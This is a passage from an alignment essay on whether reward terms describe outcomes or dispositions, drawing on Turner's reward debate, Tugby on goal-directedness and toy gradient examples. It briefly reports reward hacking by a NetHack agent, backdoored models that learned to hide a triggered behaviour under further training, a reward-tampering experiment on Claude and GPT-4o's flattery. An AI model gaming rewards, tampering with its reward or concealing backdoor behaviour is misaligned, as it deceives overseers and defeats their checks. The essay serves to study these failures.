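*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a reply to Turner, accepts both conclusions but restates them more narrowly, saying that a policy trained by current methods does not necessarily act to maximise its reward function. It adds that the researchers who design those methods do pursue high reward. They compare algorithms by how much reward the trained policies collect, as well as by efficiency and generality, and develop the ones that do well. The reply predicts that a policy trained to find cheese in a maze would look more like a reward maximiser if researchers trained it with Dreamer, an algorithm built for high performance across many tasks, than with one that was merely good enough for their study. Turner answered that the point was worth making, but that this selection by researchers was probably too weak to produce policies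 that care about reward.

On the outcome reading, a policy doesn't have to care about reward as long as it collects it. The reply therefore strengthens the claim that training will find a policy with a high total reward, and that claim should become more reliable as researchers improve their methods. But the reply doesn't support reading the individual terms as descriptions of the outcome. A better optimiser would send the delivery van across the field more reliably, but "fast" and "cheap" would still not describe the route any better.

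The right reading also depends on the type of algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports an objection from the writer gwern, who argued that reward is the optimisation target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Turner agrees about some cases, including AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition, and suspects that what matters most is how much of a system's computation goes into searching while it runs. The delivery program is an extreme case, since it scores every route and picks the one with the highest score. It doesn't learn, so the dispositional reading of training doesn't apply to it, and the outcome reading fits its complete objective exactly.

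In the standard framework, an agent both learns from the reward and tries to obtain it. Slides by de Font Reaulx (2026) describe this double role, which causes much of the disagreement. They propose separating the two roles by treating reward signals as evidence about a hidden value that the agent is trying to obtain. On this third reading, a reward term would be evidence that a system could discount if other evidence contradicted it.

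### The push on the learner and the disposition of the system

"Disposition" can refer either to a reward term's tendency to change a learner in a certain way or to the trained system's tendency to act in a certain way. A furnace that cools glass too quickly tends to make it brittle, but the brittleness is a property of the glass and remains after the furnace is switched off. Similarly, a brevity term stops changing the model when training ends, but the model's habit of answering briefly remains.

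*The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) examines dispositions of the second kind. On an older theory, a system is goal-directed if it can reach an outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and if it compensates for disturbances along the way. A falcon that adjusts its flight as its prey turns meets both requirements, as does a thermostat. On this theory, a designer's intentions do not determine the goal, since someone could build a weapon organised to kill people they never meant to harm.

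The theory has trouble with behaviour that fails to reach its goal. If a cat crouches at a mousehole and no mouse appears, its behaviour fits the goal of catching a bird as well as that of catching a mouse. One could say that its goal is to catch a mouse because it would catch one that came out. But its owner might offer it salmon just as the mouse came out, and the cat would lose interest, although it had been waiting for a mouse. Philosophers call this a *fink*, a case in which the test itself removes the disposition. An *antidote* masks the disposition, as boron rods stop a chain reaction in uranium without altering the uranium. A *mimicker* produces the effect without the disposition. For example, a bird of prey that keeps wounding its targets behaves as if wounding were its goal, when it is trying to kill.

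Tugby suggests that these problems may be a reason to treat goal-directedness as a real power of a system, one that explains, rather than just summarizes, what the system would do in various circumstances. A system could then have a goal it never achieves. Tugby presents this as an option worth exploring.

The same categories help with trained models, which Tugby does not discuss. A filter that blocks a model's harmful answers works like the boron rods, because the model inside is unchanged. OpenAI's change to GPT-4o's instructions to curb its flattery may have worked the same way. The NetHack agent was a mimicker, with a success rate that looked like that of an agent that could find the oracle.

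A disposition toward brevity can be hidden in either the reward term or the model, and someone who reads only the model's long answers can't tell which. If a correctness term offsets a brevity term throughout training, the model may never acquire a habit of brevity, in which case no prompt will bring it out. If the model has the habit but its instructions demand long answers, changing the instructions may reveal it.

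*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that outputs from a sample of conditions do not uniquely identify the dispositions behind them. It cites 2024 experiments on models with "backdoor" behaviour, which appears only after a trigger. The behaviour survived several kinds of further training and was most persistent in the largest models, and training against it could teach a model to hide it. In a second counterexample from Abel, Dabney and colleagues, two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, so they have the same return under every reward function. Reward therefore gives no basis for choosing between them, even if one would do something terrible in that state.

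Turner's definition of a "reward optimizer" is a dispositional test of this kind. Given a choice between getting reward without completing the task and completing the task without reward, such an agent reliably chooses the reward. Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step to tamper with its own reward, and Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is evidence against one disposition under one set of conditions. Turner notes that different motives can produce identical behaviour and that nobody yet knows how to tell those motives apart reliably.

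### Do the pushes combine by a rule?

If each training step adjusts a model in the direction that raises the total return fastest, that direction is the sum of the directions for the separate reward terms, just as forces add. (With GRPO's normalisation, this is not exactly true.) But this rule for a single step does not give a rule for the result of the whole run.

A small model with invented numbers shows why. Let x be an agent's skill at survival and y its readiness to use a trick. The first term's return is x, and the second's is x·y, since the trick earns reward only if the agent survives long enough to use it. The gradients of the two returns are (1, 0) and (y, x). Training starts at (0, 0) and adds the gradients at each step.

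| Step | First term only | Second term only | Both terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |
| 3 | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | (4, 3) |

At every step of the joint run, the total push is exactly the sum of the two terms' pushes. But neither separate run ever raises y, and their results add up to (3, 0), whereas the joint run's result is (4, 3). This happens because the second term's push depends on where the learner is, and the first term moves the learner to a place the second would never have reached alone.

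NetHack followed a similar course, and the outcome looks more like Mill's chemistry than his mechanics. Neither single-term run showed any sign of the hallucination trick, so adding their results could not have predicted it. The likeness to chemistry is only partial, because the agent's skill at surviving and killing monsters did carry over from the learned reward to the joint run. In the small model, someone who knew both formulas could also calculate the joint path without running it. But a developer doesn't know how a term will push a model that doesn't exist yet, and so has to run the experiment, as Mill thought chemists must.

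In NetHack, reading the complete objective literally as an outcome was enough to predict what the agent would achieve. The objective described an oracle's symbol next to the agent, and the agent learned to bring exactly that about. The objective did not require a trip down the dungeon, so expecting one was a misreading. But the literal reading was not enough to predict how the agent would get the symbol there, and the harm in a compositional failure often comes from the method.

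### Can a push that is always masked predict anything?

The dispositional reading risks becoming impossible to refute, as a law does when its defenders blame every exception on a hidden mask, meaning something that stops a disposition from showing. Tugby describes the same danger for goals. The claim that a system will reach an outcome unless something prevents it is true of every system and every outcome.

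The danger is avoidable for a term's effect on its own return. Suppose a developer raises the weight on correctness from 1 to 2 and retrains, and correctness falls from 0.50 to 0.45 while the other terms together rise from 0.30 to 0.33. At the new weight, the old model's total is 2 × 0.50 + 0.30 = 1.30 and the new model's is 2 × 0.45 + 0.33 = 1.23, so the second run missed a better policy that the developer already had. Whenever a term's return falls after its weight rises, at least one of the two models must score higher than the other on the objective the other was trained on. The scores thus provide the kind of independent evidence that Pietroski and Rey required for such excuses.

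The protected claim is modest, however. It allows a higher weight to have no effect at all, and it covers only what the term scores. Claims about other behaviour have no comparable protection, so we should attribute a tendency to a reward term only where some result would count against the attribution. For example, someone could say that the learned reward in NetHack always tended towards hallucination, but that the absence of the oracle reward masked this in one run and the new prompt wording masked it in another. That account would fit any set of results, so it explains none of them.

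On that condition, the dispositional reading is better for a single term. It remains true when terms combine, accounts for shaping bonuses, and does not imply a result that the other terms may prevent. The outcome reading is more informative for a complete objective, provided the developer has reason to think training gets close to the best policy.

### What a designer would test

The readings lead to different experiments, because they make different claims.

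| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The complete objective describes the outcome | Score many possible behaviours with the full sum, including bad ones, and see which come out on top |
| A term pushes training in a certain direction | Train at several weights and alongside different terms, and see whether the effect keeps its direction |
| The trained system has a certain disposition | Keep the system fixed and change its situation |

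The first test can be run without training a model. The delivery company could have added the speed and cheapness scores for every route on paper, and would have seen that the route through the field had the highest total. But the test only catches bad behaviour that someone has already thought of, and nobody had thought of eating a yellow mold.

The second test can show that a term lacks the stable tendency attributed to it. In the tool-call experiment by Kulkarni and colleagues, adding the execution term lowered accuracy on one-call questions without the parsing term and raised it with the parsing term. If those differences are real, it is wrong to say that the execution term "tends to improve accuracy", even with the qualifier "other things being equal". The term may still reliably increase the number of calls that run, but that is a separate claim that needs its own measurement.

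For the third test, researchers could put the trained NetHack agent on a level with the real oracle in view and a yellow mold close by, and watch where it goes. An agent disposed to seek the oracle would walk to it, while one disposed to hallucinate would head for the mold. An agent that did neither may have habits too closely tied to the first level to count as a goal. A second trial with the mold removed would show whether the agent has another way to succeed. Neither trial requires retraining, and both could distinguish agents with identical success rates in the original game.
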